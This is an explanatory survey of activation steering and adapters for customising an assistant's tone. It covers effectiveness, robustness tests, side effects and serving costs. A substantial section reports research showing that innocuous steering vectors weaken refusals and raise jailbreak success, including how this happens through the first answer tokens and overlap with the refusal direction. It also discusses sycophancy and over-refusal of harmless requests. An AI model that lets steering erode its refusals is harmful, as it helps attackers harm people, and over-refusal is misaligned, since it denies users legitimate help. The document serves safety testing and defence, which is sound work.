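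How well steering works depends as much on the kind of instruction as on the model. With steering alone at α = 2, Gemma followed 85% of instructions about capital and lower-case letters, compared with 72% with a prompt. But it followed only 13% of instructions to answer in a particular language, compared with 94% with a prompt. For instructions to put a particular word in a particular place, the figures were 11% and 89%. Adding steering to the prompt reduced success on these placement instructions from 89% to 71% at α = 1 and 50% at α = 2. Xu and colleagues had also found that simple vectors control broad traits much better than exact wording.

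SteerIF includes every type of requirement in IFEval, though not the same wording, so IFEval reveals little about how DIAL handles unfamiliar types. The DIAL team therefore also used 219 prompts from IFBench, whose types were absent from training. Compared with the prompt alone, adding DIAL at α = 1 raised the share of instructions followed on four models and lowered it on Llama and LFM2.5. The largest gain was 4.4 points, on Phi-4, and the largest loss was 4.3, on LFM2.5. At α = 0.5, the combination did worse than the prompt alone on all six models, slightly on some and clearly on others. The retailer can expect reliable gains only on the types of rule used to train the adapter.

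### Speed

Extra computation at each token would make an adapter less practical in a live service. In tests with Gemma 2 9B on the serving software vLLM, DIAL kept 96% to 99% of the unsteered model's throughput, and each token took about as long as without steering. FLAS kept 84% to 86% of the throughput. However, DIAL delays the start of a reply because it first edits every token of the request. With 32 or more requests at once, the first token took 1.17 to 1.45 times as long to arrive as without steering.

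### Combining the adapter with a prompt

The retailer should keep exact requirements in the prompt, such as the reply language, a fixed closing line or the terms of the returns policy. It can leave tone to the adapter, which offers finer control over tone and needs no contrast pairs for each new request. If the retailer only wants to adjust warmth, its existing vector may be enough. An adapter makes more sense when staff or customers keep asking for different things.

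Whether to put the tone instruction in the prompt as well depends on how much warmth the retailer wants. If the instruction is in both places, the adapter adds to the prompt's full effect. On AxBench, concept scores for the combination ranged from 1.35 to 1.69, compared with 1.29 for prompting alone. If the retailer wants only slightly warm replies, it should therefore give the tone instruction only to the adapter, at a level below 1.

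## Testing whether the customisation holds in use

A manager at the retailer now has to decide whether to release the warmth setting to customers. The tuning results are weak evidence for this decision, since the retailer picked the setting that scored best in tuning. The manager should first fix the model version, prompt, vector or adapter, layer, strength and sampling settings, then compare this setup with the assistant the retailer would otherwise use, normally the same model with a good prompt. If the retailer changes anything after a failed test, it should test again on new requests, as with tuning.

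| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Full written replies to ordinary questions | An effect that exists only in multiple-choice scores; repetition, false facts and replies that never end |
| The same questions in other wordings, languages and formats | An effect that depends on how the original questions were written |
| Behaviours the retailer did not mean to change | Side effects such as flattery or favouring one brand |
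| Control vectors that disturb the model equally | A change that almost any disturbance would produce |
| Decisions as well as questionnaires | A persona that exists only in the model's description of itself |
| Whole conversations and tasks | Fading, and rare faults that add up |

Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, which need tests of their own.

### Written replies

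A multiple-choice score depends on a single answer token, while a deployed model has to keep up the behaviour for a whole reply, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out. The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared them using published CAA vectors on two models, with three language model judges scoring the written answers:

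| Vector | Multiple-choice result | Change in score for written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Increase | +1.60 |
| Sycophancy | No increase | +1.11 |
| Refusal | Large increase | −0.13 |

The refusal vector produced no statistically significant change in written answers. A team that relied on multiple-choice tests would have approved it and rejected a sycophancy vector that worked.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) describes a model steered only at the last position of the text. Its MMLU score stayed flat however strong the steering was, because the model answered each question in one pass and so received the vector only once. In a written answer it would receive the vector again at every new token. When the experimenters steered all positions, the MMLU score fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They switched to mathematics problems with written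 working as their main test of ability.

The retailer should therefore have the steered model write full replies to about 300 real customer questions. Before anyone grades them, a program can count the replies that are empty, repetitive or hit the length limit. If none of the 300 fails these checks, the true failure rate is probably below 1% (with no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n). Perplexity is a poor substitute for this count because repetitive text is easy to predict and often scores well, as *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) notes.

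Counting faults before grading also makes the grades more reliable. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), Phi-3.5 Mini rarely produced broken text, but it hit the 512-token limit in 60% of its answers at a steering strength of 6 and in 87% to 92% at strengths of 20 and above, so the judge was scoring unfinished text. A broken answer can also look like an improvement. For example, an answer that repeats one word can pass a test for reduced flattery because it contains none.

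The retailer can then grade warmth and check every refund and delivery date against its records. Braun and colleagues found invented facts in strongly steered summaries, which a judge that scores only tone would miss. Other changes are harder to spot. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) identified 15 qualities of the writing as a whole that shifted unintentionally under steering. For six of those qualities, adding a second vector corrected the fault in 78% of cases and kept the intended behaviour 93% of the time. But those cases were all extreme, and a second vector could cause interference of its own.

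### Awkward prompts

Customers don't write like test questions. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested whether steering survives changes to the prompt when nobody retunes it. They used four ways of building a vector, six models and eight behaviours, all in multiple-choice form. For each method and model they fixed one layer and one strength, then applied three gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
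|---|---|
| Control | Probability of the target answer at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy up by at least 5 points; variance across questions no more than 0.02 |
| Ability | Average loss of no more than 2 points on general benchmarks |
| Robustness | At least 80% of the target answer's probability kept under the worst change to the test |

The changes included new answer labels, a statement that the question was part of an evaluation, and a rule that might conflict with the steering. Ding and colleagues also encoded questions in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, and rebuilt the vector from a tenth of the examples. These are the average probabilities of the target answer for refusal, using CAA:

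| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Steered, original question | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Answers labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Model told it is being evaluated | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Added rule | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector from 10% of the examples | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
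| Question in Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Ding and colleagues reported pass-or-fail results on refusal for these four models, using CAA and ITI, which takes its direction from a trained classifier. All eight combinations of model and method failed the control gate on the original prompts. CAA passed the ability gate on every model, while ITI did not pass it on any. Only CAA on Gemma passed the robustness gate.

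The Base64 result is weaker evidence against steering than it looks. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 on a two-option question, so the models may have failed to read the encoded questions. Testing an unsteered model on those questions would have settled this, but the comparison doesn't include one. The robustness gate also lacks an unsteered baseline. It divides one steered score by another, so a vector with no effect could pass. Gemma passed partly because its score on the original questions was low and had less room to fall.

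The retailer can avoid this by also running the unsteered model under every condition. Suppose steering raises warmth from 40 to 62 on ordinary questions, and from 45 to 50 on angry complaints. The steered model passes by Ding and colleagues' measure, because it keeps 50/62, or 81%, of its warmth. But steering adds only 5 points on complaints, compared with 22 on ordinary questions, so most of its effect is lost. For a shop, misspelt messages, pasted emails and other languages are more useful tests than Base64.

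### Side effects

Even a vector that works everywhere may change something else. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, measured such effects on 17 datasets. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They then looked at how far the scores moved on every dataset outside the target:

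entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

If three scores change by 0, 2 and −10 points, entanglement is the root mean square of those changes, 5.9. Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out, but it also removes the direction of each change, so the separate scores are still needed.

Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2% in all cases. The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviour (flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations). All four social behaviours would matter to a retailer, and a capability budget based on academic benchmarks would miss them.

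The side effects were hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The balance between benefit and side effects also depended on the method and the model. Here is the improvement in hallucination per unit of entanglement:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the difference-in-means direction | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
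| Removing a direction and resetting it to a reference level (ACE) | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Adding a principal component (PCA) | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

A negative number means that hallucination got worse. PCA was the best choice on Llama but one of the worst on Gemma. The best method also depended on the target behaviour. For reducing bias, LAT had the best ratio on both Gemma and Qwen, at 7.05 and 8.70. The ranking of methods was fairly stable across three sizes of Qwen2.5, so a small model may be a reasonable guide to a larger one in the same family.

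Conditional steering usually reduced the side effects, except those on bias. Siu and colleagues think the bias questions looked too much like the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so the steering switched on too often. Similarly, if a retailer wants to steer only the replies to complaints, polite questions about late parcels could also switch the steering on.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) offers a suite of 15 measures covering the target behaviour, fluency, general ability, safety and reliability. The suite would save the retailer some work, but the retailer would still have to write its own tests for behaviours such as pushing expensive products.

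### Equally disruptive controls

Some of a vector's measured effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction, rather than from the direction chosen. In a storytelling experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, but comparing it only with the unsteered model would have given a wrong estimate of its size.

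Random vectors of the same length are a common control, though vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, matched the disturbance instead. They measured it on neutral prompts with the KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities before steering (p) and after it (q):

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

They adjusted the strength of every vector until this came to between 0.09 and 0.11. For a single token, that is about the change from a 50–50 choice between two words to a 71–29 one. They set the strengths without looking at the behaviour scores, so no vector's score benefited from tuning.

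Their main test used a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. It raised the logit of the target answer relative to the other by 4.23, and they compared this with 960 control vectors:

| Control vectors | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
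| Same contrast pairs with labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's. The real vector's effect was clearly larger, and reversing the vector moved the score by −3.90, so its direction mattered. It did not meet the preset threshold when compared with the vectors made from randomly swapped labels. This is weaker evidence against the vector than it seems, because swapping labels at random can preserve much of the original direction. A quarter of those controls had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real vector, and the four with larger effects than the real vector were all above 0.8. The average over such controls can still be close to zero, as it was in Raj's experiments, because others point in the opposite direction.

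Vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real one produced 73% of its effect. That should trouble a researcher claiming that a vector is the model's representation of sycophancy. A retailer only needs to show that its vector adds clearly more warmth than random vectors that disturb the model equally. The average can still hide failures. At least seven of the 128 sycophancy questions moved 1.5 or more in the wrong direction.

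Luo and colleagues also tested whether the vector made models more truthful or just more inclined to disagree. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They scored two models in two ways. Steering improved all four results when the user was wrong but worsened three of them when the user was right, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed.

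Three people then rated short written answers. Steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite give the correct fact 17.2 percentage points more often to mistaken users and 3.1 points more often to correct ones. For Qwen, the increases were 1.6 and 0 points. The automatic judge's ratings matched the human ratings too poorly to pass the study's own check, although the judges in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* had matched human ratings closely. The retailer should therefore check its judge against a sample of human ratings.

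The same paired test works for warmth, which can lead a model to agree with the customer even when the customer is wrong. In half the test conversations, the customer could state the returns deadline correctly, and in the other half, the customer could add 30 days to it. A warm assistant should confirm the correct deadline and kindly correct the wrong one.

### Questionnaires and decisions

Asking a model to fill in a personality questionnaire is an easy way to check a persona. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers match the model's behaviour. They steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from risk, using vectors built in nine ways. The models answered two questionnaires and played two games in which they could keep flipping cards or pumping a balloon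 for more reward, at the risk of losing it.

The table counts the combinations of method, model and test in which steering clearly beat random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Choices in the games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

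Instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on choices came from wording about quantities, such as "as many cards as possible". When Kocielnik and colleagues removed such cues from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. Stronger steering didn't make the vectors built from descriptions more effective at changing choices.

Combining two vectors could also make a model report caution while taking more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of the combinations meant to produce such a conflict, depending on the model.

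A questionnaire therefore tests only how a steered model describes itself. The risk that its choices stay the same is greatest with vectors built from a description of a character, which is how developers usually make persona vectors. One of the methods that failed to change choices built its vectors this way. A financial assistant steered to be cautious might describe itself as careful and still recommend the same investments. Testing choices in a single game is not enough either, because vectors built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

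The study measured choices by the probabilities of answer tokens and covered only one trait, so other traits may behave differently. Tone is easier to test because it shows in the reply. But if the retailer wants a generous or careful persona, it should also test the decisions that go with it, such as whether to refund a damaged coat a week after the deadline. If it wants only a warmer tone, those decisions should stay the same.

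### Long conversations, reasoning and agent tasks

Most steering experiments, including AxBench, generate only about a paragraph of text. SteerCheck limited written answers to 64 tokens, and nearly all of them reached that limit.

The best evidence that good steering lasts through a chat is the 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues, but it covered only one model and five concepts. A steered model's earlier replies become part of its input, so an odd phrase that steering produced in the second reply may be recurring regularly by the tenth.

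Evidence on steering reasoning traces is mixed and comes mostly from mathematics. There, steering reduced looping in Qwen3.5-0.8B but made the models in Raj's tests less accurate. Neither result shows whether a tone or persona lasts through thousands of tokens of reasoning and appears in the final answer.

There is the least evidence for agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The card and balloon games involve decisions, but no tools, files or long plans. Small failure rates matter much more for agents. If each reply or step has a 1% chance of breaking down, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breakdown is 18% over 20 replies and 63% over 100 steps.

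The retailer could run 50 simulated conversations of 20 turns each and compare the warmth of the first, tenth and last replies with that of the prompt-only assistant's replies. If the assistant can issue refunds, the test should also check whether it refunded the right amount to the right customer. Even if the assistant passes these tests, the retailer should start with a small share of real conversations and leave steering off for any agent task it has not tested from start to finish.

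## Effects on a model's safety behaviour

A steering vector made for an innocent purpose can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even when the model still does well on ordinary tests. For example, a retailer that adds a vector to make its model warmer could unintentionally make the model more likely to help with a crime.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering chat models towards an innocuous target, answering in valid JSON, also made them more willing to help with harmful requests. They applied Stolfo and colleagues' formatting method to three models, which raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to none of 400 harmful requests without steering and to 11.5% of them with it. When an automated attacker rewrote the requests to get round the model's safety training, its success rate was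 77% without steering and 89% with it. The attacker could only send text and had no access to the steering vector.

A second vector, meant to stop the model refusing harmless requests, did more damage to safety. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the success rate of unmodified harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%.

Xiong and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the first few tokens of the answer, where steering changed the model's predictions most. A vector that favours opening a JSON structure makes the model less likely to begin with "I cannot", and the rest of the answer continues from that opening. They also found that steering moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. The three models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

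### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested a wider range of behaviours on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness, self-awareness, hallucination and coordination with other AI systems. For each vector, they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.

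Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually under 15 points for plain harmful requests, but often over 30 when simple jailbreaks were added. The effect was hard to predict from the meaning of the behaviour. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect if it made models more agreeable, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. Warmth was not tested, but it seems closer to sycophancy and openness.

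The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. The two can interfere in the same way as warmth and brevity, so a vector can look safe on plain requests and still help an attacker. As an invented example, suppose the retailer's warmth vector has length 5 and a cosine similarity of −0.2 with the refusal direction, and the retailer uses a strength of 2. Every activation then moves 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 2 units away from refusal. If the model refuses whenever the activation lies at least 3 units along the refusal direction, a plain harmful request at 6 units drops to 4 and the model still refuses. A jailbreak that lowers the same request to 4 units fails without steering, but steering lowers the request further to 2 units and the jailbreak succeeds.

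For the type of attack with the clearest effect, the correlation between the cosine similarity and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model had no such relationship. The same overlap had a greater effect in larger models. One of the vectors that point towards refusal made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

Overlap with the refusal direction probably doesn't fully explain why steering weakens refusal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors and SAE features also weakened it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so Korznikov and colleagues doubt that overlap explains their results. A direction that affected one request often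 had no effect on another. They consider the activation space fragile and poorly understood, and think even a clearly labelled feature can have effects that a developer wouldn't expect from its label. If they are right, developers can't list every dangerous direction in advance.

### When the ordinary checks pass

A customer who asks how to kill the moths in a wool coat should get an answer, but an overcautious model may refuse because of the word "kill". Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to reduce this kind of over-refusal. They separate two questions about any steering method. Efficacy is whether it changes the target behaviour, and specificity is whether it leaves everything else alone. They then divide specificity into three parts:

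- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. Here, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives a change in conditions, such as a jailbreak.

Goyal and Daumé included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples so that the vectors would preserve those refusals. The table shows results before and after steering with a difference-in-means vector. The first column of results is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. The other two columns are safety scores out of 100, based on how harmful a separate classifier judged the answers.

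| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

All four models became much easier to jailbreak with this vector, but a developer who looked only at the first two columns of results would probably have approved three of them. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics did not change significantly, so the developer would not have noticed the problem from those either. The other four steering methods had the same weakness to varying degrees.

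In Goyal and Daumé's explanation, a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, so the model's activations look more like those for a harmless one. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests then also makes it more likely to answer the disguised one. They found a similar failure outside safety. Steering models to rely on the text in the prompt, even when it contradicted what they had learned in training, also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

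### Removing the harmful part of a vector

The obvious remedy is to remove the steering vector's component along the refusal direction. Li and colleagues tried this, and in the five larger models it reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. One method that Goyal and Daumé tested removes a similar overlap by design, but safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the remedy has a limited effect because refusal involves more than one direction and because later layers may recreate the removed component.

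A more successful approach is to learn which direction to remove. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train a single direction with three aims. With that direction removed from the vector, the model should refuse harmful requests at least as often as it did without steering, should still show the intended behaviour, and should not refuse more harmless requests. They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness against plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which had played no part in training. These are the average attack success rates, in percent:

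| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering, and brought Llama to within a percentage point of its original rate. The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average, depending on the model. With them, Llama's refusal rate on borderline harmless requests was up to about 4 percentage points higher than with the original vectors. The third aim is necessary because without it, one corrected vector raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests 13 percentage points above its unsteered rate.

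This is the best evidence so far that a developer can keep the effect of steering while avoiding most of the damage to safety. It comes from three models and mainly from three easily steered behaviours, so the retailer would still have to test a corrected warmth vector. The retailer would also need a set of harmful prompts to train the correction.

### Steering towards safer answers

Developers can also use steering to make a model safer, and can treat each kind of harm differently. For example, characters in a crime game need to discuss murder without helping a player plan a real one. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) made a separate vector for each category of harm by subtracting the average activation for unsafe texts in that category from the average for safe texts. They aimed for harmless answers that stay on topic, rather than refusals.

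On Llama 3 8B, the best settings reduced the share of unsafe answers to zero in all three categories tested, from starting rates of 80% to 92.5%. When the safe texts matched the topics of the unsafe ones, coherence fell by about one point on a scale of roughly 0 to 4. General harmless texts gave better answers. On Llama 2 7B, even with general harmless texts, unsafe answers about adult content fell only from 70% to 60%. Ghosh and colleagues say that their method isn't good enough to be a product's only safety filter. They also didn't test whether a safety vector can undo the damage from another vector, so the retailer can't assume that adding a safety vector would make its warmth setting safe.

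Later methods try to apply safety steering only where it is needed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this too, and within the same answer it steers the model first towards refusal and then towards a constructive alternative.

### Is steering worse than prompting or fine-tuning?

A defender of steering could reply that every way of customising a model affects its safety. This is well established for fine-tuning. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets weakened safety training, including when developers adapted models to medicine, finance and law. One explanation, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), is again that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

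The choice of fine-tuning data can greatly affect how vulnerable a model is to attacks. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, attacks succeeded 8% of the time on the sycophancy model and 61% of the time on the hallucination model. In this case, adding the hallucination vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards cut the 61% to 22%. Adding the vector is meant to reduce how much training builds the trait into the weights.

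Prompts also affect safety. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), telling a model to act as a safety monitor raised its refusal of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that, across 13 models, system prompts mainly changed how willing a model was to refuse and had less effect on how well it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering may often work similarly, since the vectors that reduced refusal of harmful requests in Li and colleagues' tests could also reduce refusal of harmless ones.

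None of these studies shows which method is safest for a harmless customisation, such as making a model warmer. A study would need to use prompting, fine-tuning and steering to make models equally warm, then subject those models to the same attacks. Cao and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning and found that the steered models generally gave more harmful answers, but the steering vectors came from deliberately unsafe training data.

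On present evidence, steering isn't clearly worse for safety than fine-tuning, but it may well be riskier than a prompt that asks for the same tone. Safety training can limit how far a model follows an instruction to be warm, whereas an always-on vector steers the model on harmful and harmless requests alike. This expected difference is inferred from how the two methods work rather than measured.

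### Repeating the safety tests

Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model against attacks before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. A result at one strength may not hold at another. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, attack success fell to 14.5% as the steering strength rose, then climbed back to 22% at higher strengths. In Li and Kasneci's tests, Llama became less safe whether they added or subtracted the original vectors, so a slider that runs from cool to warm needs testing in both directions.

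Testing on one safety benchmark isn't enough either. When Tang and colleagues used preventative steering against sycophancy on Qwen2.5 14B, the model's safety didn't change on one benchmark, improved on a second and worsened on a third, where unsafe answers rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores barely changed. The retailer should therefore test each setting it plans to offer on plain harmful requests, several kinds of jailbreak and harmless requests that look suspicious, and compare the results with the unsteered model's.

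### Who may set the controls

A company has to test every setting it offers, which limits how much freedom it can give its users. No team can test every feature at every strength, but even a small one can test a few labelled levels of warmth and brevity.

Before releasing Ember, its service for steering models through their features, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers can request access to the removed features. Goodfire also filters users' inputs and the model's outputs. Removing harmful features makes deliberate misuse harder, but it can't prevent the accidents that Korznikov and colleagues describe, where the feature responsible has an innocent label. The output filter is more useful against these accidents because it can catch a harmful answer whatever caused it. Goodfire gives no figures for how well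 either measure works.

Adapters that take written instructions need similar limits. *MetaSteer* (2026), which tested a newer trained method of this general kind, found that steering weakened refusal in some contexts. If the retailer lets customers describe the tone they want, it should screen that description as carefully as the chat. A safer design would offer customers a few tested settings, let only the developers change vectors, layers and strengths, and check every answer with a filter that steering doesn't affect.

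## Serving a steered model to many users

Once the retailer releases its warmth setting, one copy of the model may have to answer dozens of customers at once, some with steering and some without. Adding the vector takes almost no arithmetic, but mixing steered and unsteered requests is difficult because the software that makes shared serving fast works best when every request goes through the same computation.

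### How a server shares one model

A model first processes all the tokens of the prompt together, which is called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each decoding step uses all the model's weights, and reading them from GPU memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Serving engines such as the open-source vLLM therefore group requests into a batch, so that each read of the weights advances all of them. Requests join and leave the batch continuously.

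The server also keeps a KV cache, which holds the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. If every chat begins with the same company instructions, the server can process those instructions once and reuse the result for everyone.

### What steering complicates

Customers in the same batch may need different amounts of the warmth vector v:

| Customer | Setting | Tokens in this step | Added to each token |
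|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral | 1 | Nothing |
| B | Friendly | 1 | v |
| C, who has just sent a question | Very warm | 40 | 2v |

The model processes all 42 tokens as one block, so the server has to track which tokens belong to which request, and this changes at every step. vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in for vLLM that the UK government published in 2026, looks up where each request's tokens start and end in the block and applies that request's steering only to them.

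The KV cache can carry one customer's steering over to another. If the retailer steers the shared instructions at layer 14, this changes the keys and values stored for them at every later layer. A server that matches cached prompts by text alone could then reuse customer C's keys and values for customer A, who would get warmer replies than the neutral setting should produce.

The server can avoid this by keeping a separate cached copy for each vector and strength, but the copies take up memory. In Llama 2 7B, each token needs two lists of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, or about half a megabyte at 2 bytes per number. For 500 tokens of instructions, that is about 260 megabytes per setting. Three labelled levels of warmth would need about 790 megabytes, and a slider with 201 positions could need 53 gigabytes. Many newer models store less per token, but the memory needed still grows in proportion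 to the number of settings.

A solution that takes less computation is to leave the shared instructions unsteered and add the vector only after them. CAA already works this way, since it steers only the tokens after the user's prompt. The retailer should tune the strength with the vector applied this way. If a customer changes the setting during a chat, the cached entries for earlier replies still reflect the old setting, so the server has to recompute them to remove its effect.

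Steering can also fail when an engine replays a recorded sequence of operations. Researchers usually steer with a hook, a small function that runs after a chosen layer and edits its output. A graphics processor normally needs a separate launch for each operation, and *Titan-Llama* (2026), which adds memory modules to language models, notes that these launches can add significant delay when the model handles one request at a time. Engines reduce this delay by recording the whole sequence as a CUDA graph and replaying it. vLLM makes these recordings when it starts up, and *Breaking the Ice* (2026) explains that it needs a separate one for each batch size. An ordinary hook isn't part of the recording, so it doesn't run during the replay. The developer has to either switch the graphs off, which slows the server, or build the steering into them.

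Large models also have to be split across several processors. If different machines hold different layers, only the machine with the steered layer needs the vector. If several processors share the work of each layer, each has its own copy of the residual stream, and they must all add the same vector or the copies will differ. vLLM-Lens adds the vector on all of these processors but reads activations from only one.

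*VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models in vLLM, notes that the engine stores the residual stream as two separate parts, and the paper's hook edits their sum. Adding a fixed vector to either part gives the same total, but a method that first measures the activation, such as conditional steering, would get a wrong reading from one part alone.

### The cost on paper

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* compares the arithmetic for a vector with the arithmetic for a longer prompt. For a model with L layers, H attention heads and n numbers per activation, writing one token after T earlier ones takes about

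L(24n² + 4nT + 3HT)

operations, where each addition or multiplication counts as one. The first term is the work done with the weights, and the other two are attention to earlier tokens. A vector at one layer adds n operations per token if the server has already multiplied it by its strength.

An instruction of S tokens placed before a request of P tokens adds

SL(24n² + 2n(2P + S))

operations to prefill and L(4nS + 3HS) to each decoding step. The table applies these formulas to Llama 2 7B, with a 100-token instruction, a 20-token request and a 128-token answer.

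| | Prefill | Each answer token |
|---|---|---|
| No customisation | 258 billion | 13 billion |
| Added by the instruction | 1,292 billion | 53 million |
| Added by a vector at one layer | 82,000 | 4,096 |

The vector increases the work for each answer token by about 0.00003%. The instruction increases it by 0.4% and makes prefill about six times as large. Over the whole request and answer, the instruction increases the work by roughly two thirds. Its share is much smaller for long inputs, at less than 1% of prefill for a 16,000-token request.

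But a retailer would send the same instruction with every request, so the server could cache it. The remaining extra computation would be for later tokens to attend to the instruction, which is about 0.4% of the total arithmetic in this example. Caching therefore removes most of steering's advantage over a prompt.

### The cost in practice

Measured slowdowns are far larger than the arithmetic suggests. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer, a steering system that runs on vLLM, and tested it on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used all-zero steering vectors so that steering would not change the answers' length. The table shows tokens per second.

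| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 | 58.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors at all layers | 44.4 | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

Steering one layer reduced speed by 4% to 10% when requests were batched. Steering with three vectors at every layer reduced it by 23% to 34% for a single request, which a customer might notice.

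For single requests with short answers, each token took about 14.8 milliseconds without steering and 16.5 with one steered layer. A graphics processor can add a few thousand numbers in a tiny fraction of the extra 1.7 milliseconds. Steering the other 27 layers as well added only 2.3 milliseconds more, or less than 0.1 per layer. Most of the delay from the first layer therefore looks like fixed overhead from having steering switched on, such as tracking requests or losing some of the engine's optimisations.

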